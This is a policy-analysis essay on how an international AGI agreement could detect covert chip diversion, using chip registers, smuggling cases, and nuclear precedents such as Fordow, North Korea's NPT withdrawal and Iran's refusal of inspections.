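The AI Futures Project's supplement to *AI 2040* on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before its deal with the United States takes effect, and that both the diversion and the American countermeasures are competent. The estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total, with 80 percent confidence, according to a reader's comment that quotes it on the project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026). The median is about 0.5 percent, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One of the scenario's authors thinks a secret American project could probably divert a similar share, although the team studied that case less closely.

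The scenario's 1.5 million chips are fifteen times the 100,000 that *How to Catch a GPU* estimates a state might conceal at one site. The two estimates are closer than they look, because a state could divide its hidden chips among several sites and the scenario assumes a much larger world stock. Half a percent of today's 20 million chips would be about 100,000. The 1.5 million is also what the state could divert at the start, before anyone has had a chance to find the chips. At the efficiency of today's H100s, they would draw about 2,000 MW, so keeping them secret for years would be much harder than diverting them.

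The AI Futures Project expects a hidden cluster to be slow as well. Its best guess is that cutting computing power tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Forethought's calculation about stockpiled chips used a factor of five. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the project's conclusion that a state hiding 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That share is slightly above the top of the quoted range.

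That conclusion is sensitive to the factor of six. An explosion that would last six months with all the world's chips would last about 13 years with 1.5 percent of them, or about 5 years at the low end of the interval and 22 at the high end. This calculation mainly shows how wide the uncertainty is, because it extrapolates the project's estimate well beyond a tenfold cut and no real competitor would have all the world's chips. Five years would still be plenty of time to agree on an embargo if somebody discovers the undeclared project in its first year or two.

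In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide. The authors give it less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. One of them puts the overall risk for Plan A higher, at around 20 percent, including cases where a secret project overtakes the deal and cases where it is on course to do so and forces the other side to react. The same author considers the collapse or serious decay of the deal a greater danger and cites a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent in the first ten years.

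These are judgments by the people who designed the plan, and the follow-up post says that members of the team had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain. Part of their confidence about the later years depends on technology that does not yet exist, such as reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing their secrets. One reader objected that a secret project might be worthwhile for China even if it never wins, because signing the deal slows the United States down, so attempts would be more common than the team expects. Another thought that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat. The reply was that even a government that fears AI could still gain power from a system more capable than the treaty allows.

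One reader doubted that the secret project's chips would last much beyond five years, which would cripple a ten-year project that couldn't replace them. But the project could use the forbidden algorithms. Plan A allows for this and relies on the project having too few chips to exploit them, which makes finding hidden chips early even more important.

Finding undeclared clusters also gets harder if the world keeps building data centres. To rule out a secret cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors must account for 99 percent of the world's total if that total is 50 million, and 99.9 percent if it is 500 million.

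### When the duty to report begins

Finding a site early does not prove a violation if the owner's report is not due yet. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem. Under the IAEA's original rule, states normally had to submit design information on a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A state could therefore build almost an entire enrichment plant in secret without breaking the rule. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's board adopted an earlier deadline, called modified Code 3.1. A state must now inform the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

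Iran accepted the modified code in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the old one. The IAEA answered that a state could not make this change on its own. In September 2009 Iran told the agency that it was building a second enrichment plant. A few days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France publicly accused Iran of keeping the plant secret. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom, and American officials said they had been watching it for several years.

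Whether Iran had broken the rules depended on which deadline applied. Iran said that it began the project in the second half of 2007 and expected the plant to operate in 2011. Its report was more than a year early under the old rule but about two years late under the modified code. The IAEA held that the modified code still applied and found Iran in breach of it. The agency also had satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran had decided on an enrichment plant by 2006, it would have broken the modified code even by its own account of when it stopped following the code. But the images could not show when Iran made that decision.

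Enrichment at Fordow began around the end of 2011. The old rule would have required Iran to report the plant by about the middle of that year, roughly four years later than the modified code required. Those extra years to respond existed only because the legal duty to report began when construction did. The UN Security Council imposed further sanctions in June 2010, almost nine months after the plant was disclosed, but Iran still finished and opened it.

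An AI agreement must also set a date when the duty to report begins. In the invented timeline used earlier, the chips power on in month 15, the decisive advantage comes in month 26, and an embargo takes eight months. Suppose a satellite analyst recognises the secret data centre in month 6, three months into construction. If the duty begins with the decision to build, the site is already a violation, and the response margin is 12 months. If reports are due six months before power-on, the others must wait until month 9 to respond, and the margin is nine months. If the duty begins only when the chips are running, they must wait until month 15, and the margin is three months.

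The definition in MIRI's draft refers to sets of AI chips, and a half-finished building contains none. On that wording alone, the offence begins when the chips arrive, after most of the construction is done. To cover the construction period, an agreement needs a separate duty to report planned sites. The earliest this duty could apply is the decision to build, as under modified Code 3.1, but a government can lie about when it decided. The dates of permits, power contracts and the start of digging are harder to fake, so a sensible rule would require a report at whichever of these events comes first.

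Even if the legal duty to declare begins early, enforcing it depends on someone noticing the site. The cooling equipment that distinguishes a large data centre usually goes in after the shell is standing. If analysts can recognise the building only in month 12, the margin falls to six months, however early the duty began. Informants and supplier records are therefore especially valuable in the first months of construction, before satellite images show anything distinctive.

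### What falling computing needs do to the trigger

The 10 MW boundary is useful only while a dangerous project needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and better chips fit more operations into a smaller building. If a dangerous project needed 100,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halved every year, it would reach 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. If the requirement fell by two-thirds every year, it would reach those levels in about two and four years. Distributed training could make the boundary obsolete sooner, since a large project would no longer need a large site.

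Members could respond by lowering the reporting limit, but this would increase inspectors' work faster than it increases safety. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Lowering the limit from 10 MW to 0.1 MW would give inspectors between 8 and 90 times as many declared sites to check, while undeclared sites would look like ordinary buildings. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no agreement between states that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

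This makes the trigger most useful in the early years of an agreement, when inspectors may not yet be ready to use it. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with serious effort. If the computing power a project needs is falling to a third each year, three years of preparation would cut it from 100,000 H100-equivalents to fewer than 4,000, which is already below the size that satellites can reliably find.

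The decline is less damaging if no new chips can reach secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement starts, because any clusters they missed could not grow. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so tracking new chips from the factory should be much easier than finding old ones. The chips that have already disappeared would remain a problem, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

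## Large chip acquisitions as a trigger

A state usually has to order AI chips long before it can run them, so a purchase can give an even earlier warning than a building site. In the invented timeline used earlier, the defector orders its chips three months before construction starts and 15 months before power-on. Real buyers also have to plan ahead. The Institute for Progress reports that in October 2025 Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, expected a backlog of orders worth $500 billion for 2025 and 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on new computing power, because extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Buyers who want a very large number of chips therefore have to wait for them, and the sellers know who those buyers are.

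### A supply chain with few companies

Inspectors could count new AI chips because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins each processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data fast enough for AI. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could track every new chip through these few sites, and that members could halt production as a last resort.

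Inspectors could also check one company's figures against another's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) already does a rough version of this from outside the companies, by estimating how much processor, packaging and memory output the leading chip designers use. Suppose a chip needs six stacks of memory, memory makers deliver 6.6 million stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports a million finished chips. The other 600,000 stacks would be enough for another 100,000 chips. They may be faulty or in storage, but the plant would have to show inspectors where they are.

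### Following a chip to its data centre

Seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include a register of chip locations. The study itself would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility, and would presume that any transfer out of this system is forbidden. A register along these lines could work as follows:

1. The packaging plant records a serial number for each finished chip, together with an electronic key inside the chip that is hard to copy.
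2. The server maker records which chips go into which server and accounts for the faulty ones.
3. The buyer declares the owner, the user, the purpose and the destination before the servers ship.
4. Inspectors confirm that the servers have arrived and that the keys match.
5. The owner reports every later sale, move or disposal.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, drafted a simpler rule for American export controls. It would cover any sale or move of more than 100 controlled chips that involves a foreign place or owner. Whoever starts the deal would have a month to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces the controls.

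They also want a way to verify roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025 would require this feature on restricted chips within six months.

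This method suits export controls, which only need to establish that a chip is not in China. It would help a joint AGI project less, because a defector could move chips to a hidden site elsewhere in its own country and still pass the check. Inspectors would have to count the chips in the building, and they could not rely on serial numbers alone. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An electronic key inside the chip should prevent this.

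The strongest ground for a penalty is missing chips, for example if a supplier shipped 10,000 to a site and inspectors find 7,000. Weaker evidence can appear sooner, such as an order that a small firm without a data centre cannot explain, or an owner stockpiling far more chips than its declared projects need. Suppose the chips in the invented timeline arrive in month 12 and then disappear. If inspectors notice within two months and the embargo takes eight, the response margin is 26 − 12 − 2 − 8 = 4 months, compared with 14 when the order itself is the trigger. Members could respond to a strange order with questions and penalise only missing chips, but they would then give up most of the extra time.

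### How many chips have no known owner

No such register exists yet. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which infers sales and ownership from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, so these figures measure the computing power sold by the end of 2025, not the number of physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to smaller or unknown companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

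A limit of a million H100-equivalents is too loose to be reassuring. A cluster of that size, running at half its peak speed, could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 23 days. Epoch AI's count of the world's chips has also been off by about that much. In April 2026 it discovered that it had overstated the total by around a million H100-equivalents because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category.

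Installation delays create a bigger gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. On that assumption, only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The other four million, nearly as many as have no traced owner, were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation for ordinary reasons. An outside analyst cannot easily tell a delayed chip from a diverted one, but could with a register of confirmed arrivals.

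The total is also growing fast. The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. If the unexplained share stays at 5 percent while the total grows 2.5-fold, the maximum size of a hidden cluster rises from one million to 2.5 million in a year.

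Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of this computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the world's stock to five American companies, and a quarter to Google alone. A trigger on acquisitions would therefore barely restrain the United States and would mainly affect members that still have to buy their chips.

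### How long smuggling stays hidden

AI chip smuggling into China is the closest thing to a real test of how quickly anyone notices a diversion. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

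Grunewald and Fist's model has two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy from resellers in other countries, and the total depends on how many sellers operate in China (38 to 150) and how many chips each one sells a month (17 to 1,000). In the second, smugglers set up working cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, order larger batches directly and send some of the chips on to China. The inputs come from press investigations and online listings, so the result is an extrapolation from known cases, as Grunewald and Fist say.

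One of those cases shows how a check on arrival can fail. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website, and rented data centre space where any visiting Nvidia staff would find the chips. The chips left for China some weeks later. Detecting the move would have required a later inspection or chips that kept reporting their location.

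Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 has a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines a calculation based on chips that left legitimate channels (a median of 530,000) with one based on chips for sale in China (700,000). The first relies heavily on a guess that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which Epoch AI based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. The top of the interval exceeds the limit of one million that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a hidden cluster, but smuggled chips go to many buyers and nobody has shown that they are in one place.

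Known and alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that total. In one, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. A register would be designed to catch this sort of discrepancy. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

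The other is a criminal case about servers made by Super Micro. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports another arrest, that of a Californian company owner accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million of servers.

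Customs records can also expose smuggling. A September 2026 comparison described on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The table shows how long these activities took to become public. Its first row is based on Allen's testimony that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024 and that journalists had interviewed members of eight networks by mid-2024.

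| Evidence | When the chips moved | When it became public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with eight smuggling networks | from early 2024 | mid-2024 | up to about 6 months |
| Grunewald and Fist's estimate | 2024 | June 2025 | 6 to 17 months |
| Super Micro case, start of the alleged scheme | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 months |
| Super Micro case, servers allegedly traced to China | April–May 2025 | March 2026 | about 10 months |
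| Mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures | 2024–25 | September 2026 | 9 to 32 months |

Governments may know sooner than the public. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI notes that American officials paused shipments to the main buyer long before the indictment appeared. But other members of a joint project would need evidence they could see, so a prosecutor's secret file would not help them much. If the lag is ten months instead of two, the margin for missing chips in the invented timeline falls from four months to minus four.

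A well-funded inspectorate should be faster than the American agency, which spent about $55 million on enforcing all its export controls in 2024. Grunewald and Fist calculate that chip smugglers could probably spend over 15 times as much as the agency could on enforcing the AI chip controls. The agency had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A treaty could also make the reports compulsory and require monthly comparisons of customs figures. But a government that controls its own customs service and police would be a harder opponent for the inspectors than a private broker.

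A defector that buys chips in small batches also risks exposure with each order. Collecting 100,000 chips in orders of 2,400 would take 42 orders. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 88 percent. Epoch AI points out that one discovery can lead investigators to earlier orders. Using a different front company for each order would weaken that link.

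### Innocent reasons to buy a lot of chips

Even a fully documented order is weak evidence of what the buyer plans to do with the chips. A cloud company, a government building a reserve against shortages and a secret AGI project could all buy the same servers from the same supplier.

The company that buys chips may not be the one that uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but OpenAI rents almost all of its hardware from cloud companies. The chips' location can also be misleading. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the United States that acquired advanced chips. Some of these companies leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia. A register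 therefore has to record who owns a chip, who uses it and where it is, and keep all three up to date.

Idle chips are more suspicious, because few companies can afford to leave them unused. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, the largest specialised AI cloud company, had about 79,000 processors waiting for power at the end of 2025, or 15 percent of its stock. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that is $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion of idle equipment. Epoch AI assumes that the company cut the typical wait from about three months to five weeks during the year. A private firm that kept a large stock idle for six months would need to explain why.

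The same test works badly for governments, which do not need to earn a return on their chips and may reasonably fear losing access to more. The joint project could add to that fear if its main penalty is an embargo on AI-related trade. A loyal member worried about a false accusation would then have a reason to stockpile chips, which would look like preparation for defection.

### Total holdings or unregistered transfers

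Members could base the penalty on the number of chips a country holds, or on chips that are transferred or moved without an entry in the register. The United States once planned a limit similar to the first, but on imports. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes a rule that would have let each country in a middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Countries that aligned their own controls with American ones could have imported up to twice as many. The US government dropped the rule in May 2025.

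Ordinary growth soon exceeds a fixed ceiling. If a member's chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world sales, it passes a ceiling of twice its present holdings in about nine months and a ceiling of five times in 21 months. The member would set off the alarm just by keeping up with the market, and its companies could avoid that only by turning away business. The members could keep raising the ceiling, but they would have to negotiate each increase.

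An unregistered transfer is much easier for an honest owner to avoid. A cloud company can grow tenfold without triggering an alarm as long as it files its reports. Some false alarms would remain, because people make typing errors, chips break and small resellers miss deadlines. A minimum size such as Grunewald and Fist's 100 chips would remove many of these. An owner can usually clear up the rest by showing an inspector the chips, which a defector cannot do without revealing its secret site. The members therefore have good reason to tie the penalty to unregistered transfers.

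However, a rule on transfers would not stop a member from registering every chip, building up an enormous stock and then using it to break out. The members would still need a ceiling on holdings to keep the breakout time long. They could inspect or renegotiate when a member approaches the ceiling, and apply automatic penalties only when chips leave the register.

### Chips made at home

The biggest gap in any chip register is chips that never enter it. A state with its own chip industry could under-report its factories' output and send the unreported chips to a secret cluster, without a foreign seller or border crossing that might expose the diversion.

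China is the obvious case. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

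Even a small share can be a lot of chips to lose track of. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia sold nearly seven million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, so 5 percent of a full year's sales would be more than 400,000. That is over four times the number a state might conceal at one site, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Under the same aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, so its output would rise fivefold even as its share fell.

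Some of Huawei's supply has come from abroad. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made two to three million processor dies for Huawei, enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips, and that TSMC was under investigation over this. If the most important manufacturer in the supply chain can make that many dies for a restricted customer, the register has to start by recording who orders them, well before the finished chips are numbered.

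Secret chip factories are a less immediate worry than known factories that report false production figures. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a covert plant for frontier chips infeasible today because such plants are too large and complex, and expects this to remain true for some years. At a known factory, inspectors could compare declared output with purchases of wafers, memory and lithography equipment, but only if the state lets them in and some of those supplies come from outside the country. The paper proposes halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. If a member keeps such a factory running and shuts inspectors out, the other members will have no production count to dispute, so the refusal itself would have to trigger the penalty.

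## Withdrawal notices and refused inspections as triggers

When a member refuses inspectors or gives notice that it is leaving, the other members learn of it from the member itself, without having to find a hidden building or trace a missing shipment. This reduces the detection delay in the response margin to almost nothing, which saves one to four months in the hypothetical timeline used earlier.

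Withdrawal notices and refused inspections are much harder to interpret. A government can have many reasons to leave an agreement or keep foreign officials out of a building. Treaties also usually let members leave, so a penalty for leaving would punish a state for something the agreement allows.

### Whether to penalise a state for giving notice

The main argument for a penalty is that the defector chooses when to give notice, and may wait until it is ready. The table applies the invented timeline to a defector that announces its withdrawal at different stages. As before, the other members need three months to agree on an embargo, and the embargo takes another five months to hurt the defector. The last column assumes a 12-month notice period during which no embargo can begin.

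| Stage at which the defector gives notice | Breakout time from notice | Margin if the embargo starts once agreed | Margin if the embargo waits 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ordering chips | 26 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Start of construction | 23 months | 15 months | 6 months |
| Power-on | 11 months | 3 months | −6 months |
| Start of training | 10 months | 2 months | −7 months |
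| AI that can do AI research | 6 months | −2 months | −11 months |

A government that gives notice before buying any chips poses little danger, but an embargo comes too late to stop one that prepares first and announces its departure once its system can do AI research, even if the others start work the same day. The last column shows that a long notice period can even help the defector, because the others have to treat it as an ordinary member for a year. A notice period protects the other members only if the departing state has to stop or surrender something when the period begins.

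A penalty for giving notice also makes joining less attractive. Suppose a government values membership at 20, as in the earlier example, and sees a 30 percent chance that it will eventually want to leave for reasons unrelated to AGI. If the penalty is 60, the expected value of joining falls from 20 to 2.

The penalty would also fall mainly on states with nothing to hide. In the earlier example, a secret defection had about a 60 percent chance of timely punishment. If giving notice makes punishment certain, a defector does better to remain a member and defect in secret, so few defectors would give notice.

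Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, has made this calculation in public. He thought Iran should leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only once it had a nuclear weapon, because merely announcing or debating withdrawal could do Iran further harm. His remark supports both arguments, since he would delay notice until it was too late for anyone to respond, and he would do so to avoid the harm that earlier notice could bring.

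### The right to leave in Article X

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The withdrawing member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are.

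Experts disagree about how freely states may withdraw from the NPT. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, considers the right to withdraw undeniable, so in *Dealing Preventively with NPT Withdrawal* (2020) he looks for ways to dissuade states from using it. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), read the right more narrowly because of how the clause was negotiated. American and Soviet negotiators took most of it from the 1963 treaty banning above-ground nuclear tests, which required a withdrawing state only to notify the other parties. In 1967 they added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Brazil complained that this would limit the right to withdraw. The Soviet delegate agreed, and said the treaty's effectiveness was bound to depend on the Council's powers.

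Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that if the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace, it may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT, add that the treaty's wording allows the Council to judge whether a state's reasons for withdrawing are good enough.

The two views are compatible in practice. The UN Security Council's authority comes from the UN Charter, so it can act against a threat to peace even if a treaty allows the conduct behind it. A joint AGI project could appeal to the Council too, but the United States and China, the two states best placed to build AGI alone, can each veto its decisions. The project's agreement would therefore need to give the project its own powers over departing members.

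### How North Korea left

North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn from the NPT, and it announced its withdrawal twice. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, and inspectors found that the plutonium it reported did not match its nuclear waste. The agency asked to inspect sites it had not seen before. On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and the inspection request, which it said relied on fabricated intelligence.

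On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, most of the Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but China objected. The resolution that passed in May only called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal and admit inspectors.

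North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice around 11 June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, credits the suspension to the Agreed Framework, but North Korea and the United States only made that deal sixteen months later, in October 1994. The deal did freeze North Korea's plutonium programme for nearly a decade.

It broke down in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium in secret. On 10 January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, arguing that one day's notice was enough because the rest of the three-month notice period had run in 1993. It expelled the inspectors at around the same time. China again blocked action in the Security Council and insisted on negotiations.

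On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. Five days later the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions: an embargo on arms and luxury goods, an asset freeze, a travel ban and limits on other trade. Goldschmidt calls them much too mild and much too late. In 2009, more than six years after North Korea's withdrawal, the Council demanded that North Korea retract it (*Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*).

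The Council had 45 months to act between the withdrawal and the test, and more than 13 years counting from the first notice. Detection was immediate, but the chance of timely punishment was close to zero because one permanent member was unwilling. A withdrawal trigger would not have helped here without a prior commitment to act on it. The first notice was still a useful warning because it led to talks and eventually to the freeze.

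An AI agreement should state that suspending a withdrawal notice cancels it, so that a state that later decides to leave must restart the full notice period. Otherwise a member could give notice, suspend it on the last day and keep the right to leave with a day's notice.

### Plans for an agreed response

The Security Council's main general response was Resolution 1887, which it passed unanimously in September 2009. The United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009) gives the full text. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand their material and equipment back if the buyer leaves or breaks its safeguards agreement, and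 urged them to require that inspections of those exports continue after the buyer ends its agreement.

Goldschmidt points out two gaps in the resolution. The provision on continued inspections does not cover anything a state has built itself, and the Council did not adopt the resolution under the part of the Charter that makes the Council's decisions binding.

Under his own plan, the Council would settle its response before anyone knows which country will leave. A binding general resolution would declare that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT is a threat to international peace. When a country gave notice, the Council would meet at once to choose sanctions, which would apply as soon as the withdrawal took effect. The members in the example above need three months to agree on an embargo, and they could do this during the NPT's three-month notice period, so the embargo would not be delayed.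 The five permanent members would also state that none of them intends to veto such sanctions if it is the only one opposed. That promise would not be binding, but if it had existed in 2003, China would have had to break it openly to block sanctions.

When a country leaves the NPT, its ordinary safeguards agreement lapses, so it can legally use formerly inspected plants to make weapons. Under the second part of Goldschmidt's plan, exporters would supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries that had accepted an older type of agreement, which covers a specific facility and survives withdrawal.

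He also proposes acting before a state tries to leave. If the IAEA found a country in breach of its safeguards agreement, the Council would automatically give inspectors wider access and order the country to suspend its work on nuclear fuel. If the country did not comply within 60 days, the Council would meet to impose sanctions. Permanent members would keep their veto, and the severity of the sanctions would remain undecided.

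Other governments have made similar proposals. In 2004 Germany suggested that a state in breach of the NPT should have no right to withdraw, and France wanted departing states to return imported nuclear materials and technology. None of this has become binding law. Governments were still discussing the question about twenty years after North Korea left, in working papers by the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (*Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal*, 2022, twelve countries) and the Vienna Group of Ten (*Addressing "Vienna issues"*, 2024, eleven countries). Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, says the failure to act has not come from a lack of ideas. Members of an AI agreement would probably find it easiest to agree on exit rules at the start, when none of them expects to leave.

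### Iran's refusal to admit inspectors

A state can also stop cooperating without withdrawing from a treaty, as Iran has done in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the early-reporting rule at issue over Fordow, known as modified Code 3.1. Inspectors also lost access to its centrifuge workshops, so the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges Iran has.

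On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It also reports that the two sides agreed in Cairo in September on steps to restore inspections, and that Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on its programme.

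In November 2026, after further strikes that year, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent since June 2025. The agency last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, which its director general considered enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks, so inspectors had missed about 17 in a row.

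Iran had not given notice of withdrawal from the NPT. Its foreign ministry said in June 2025 that members of parliament were preparing a bill to leave. Lawmakers submitted one in September 2026 and were still debating withdrawal in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Staying in the treaty while refusing most inspections has let Iran keep its legal status as a member while keeping parts of its nuclear program secret.

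Iran's refusal of inspections does not prove that it is building a weapon. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening new attacks, and that it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports the Iranian ambassador's complaint that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. A government that has been bombed has a reason to hide what survived, whatever its plans. Iran also told the agency it was worried about leaks after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

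Some of the facts fit this explanation better than others. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not damage. Three are units of the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited in June 2026, but they had no access to the other ten during the period the report covers. The agency also wanted to examine the design of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the war. It offered to do this at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran, where the plant's condition would not endanger anyone.

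An offer like this is a good way to test an excuse because it removes the stated obstacle. The result is still ambiguous in this case, because the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, and Iran may fear that whoever learns its location will bomb it.

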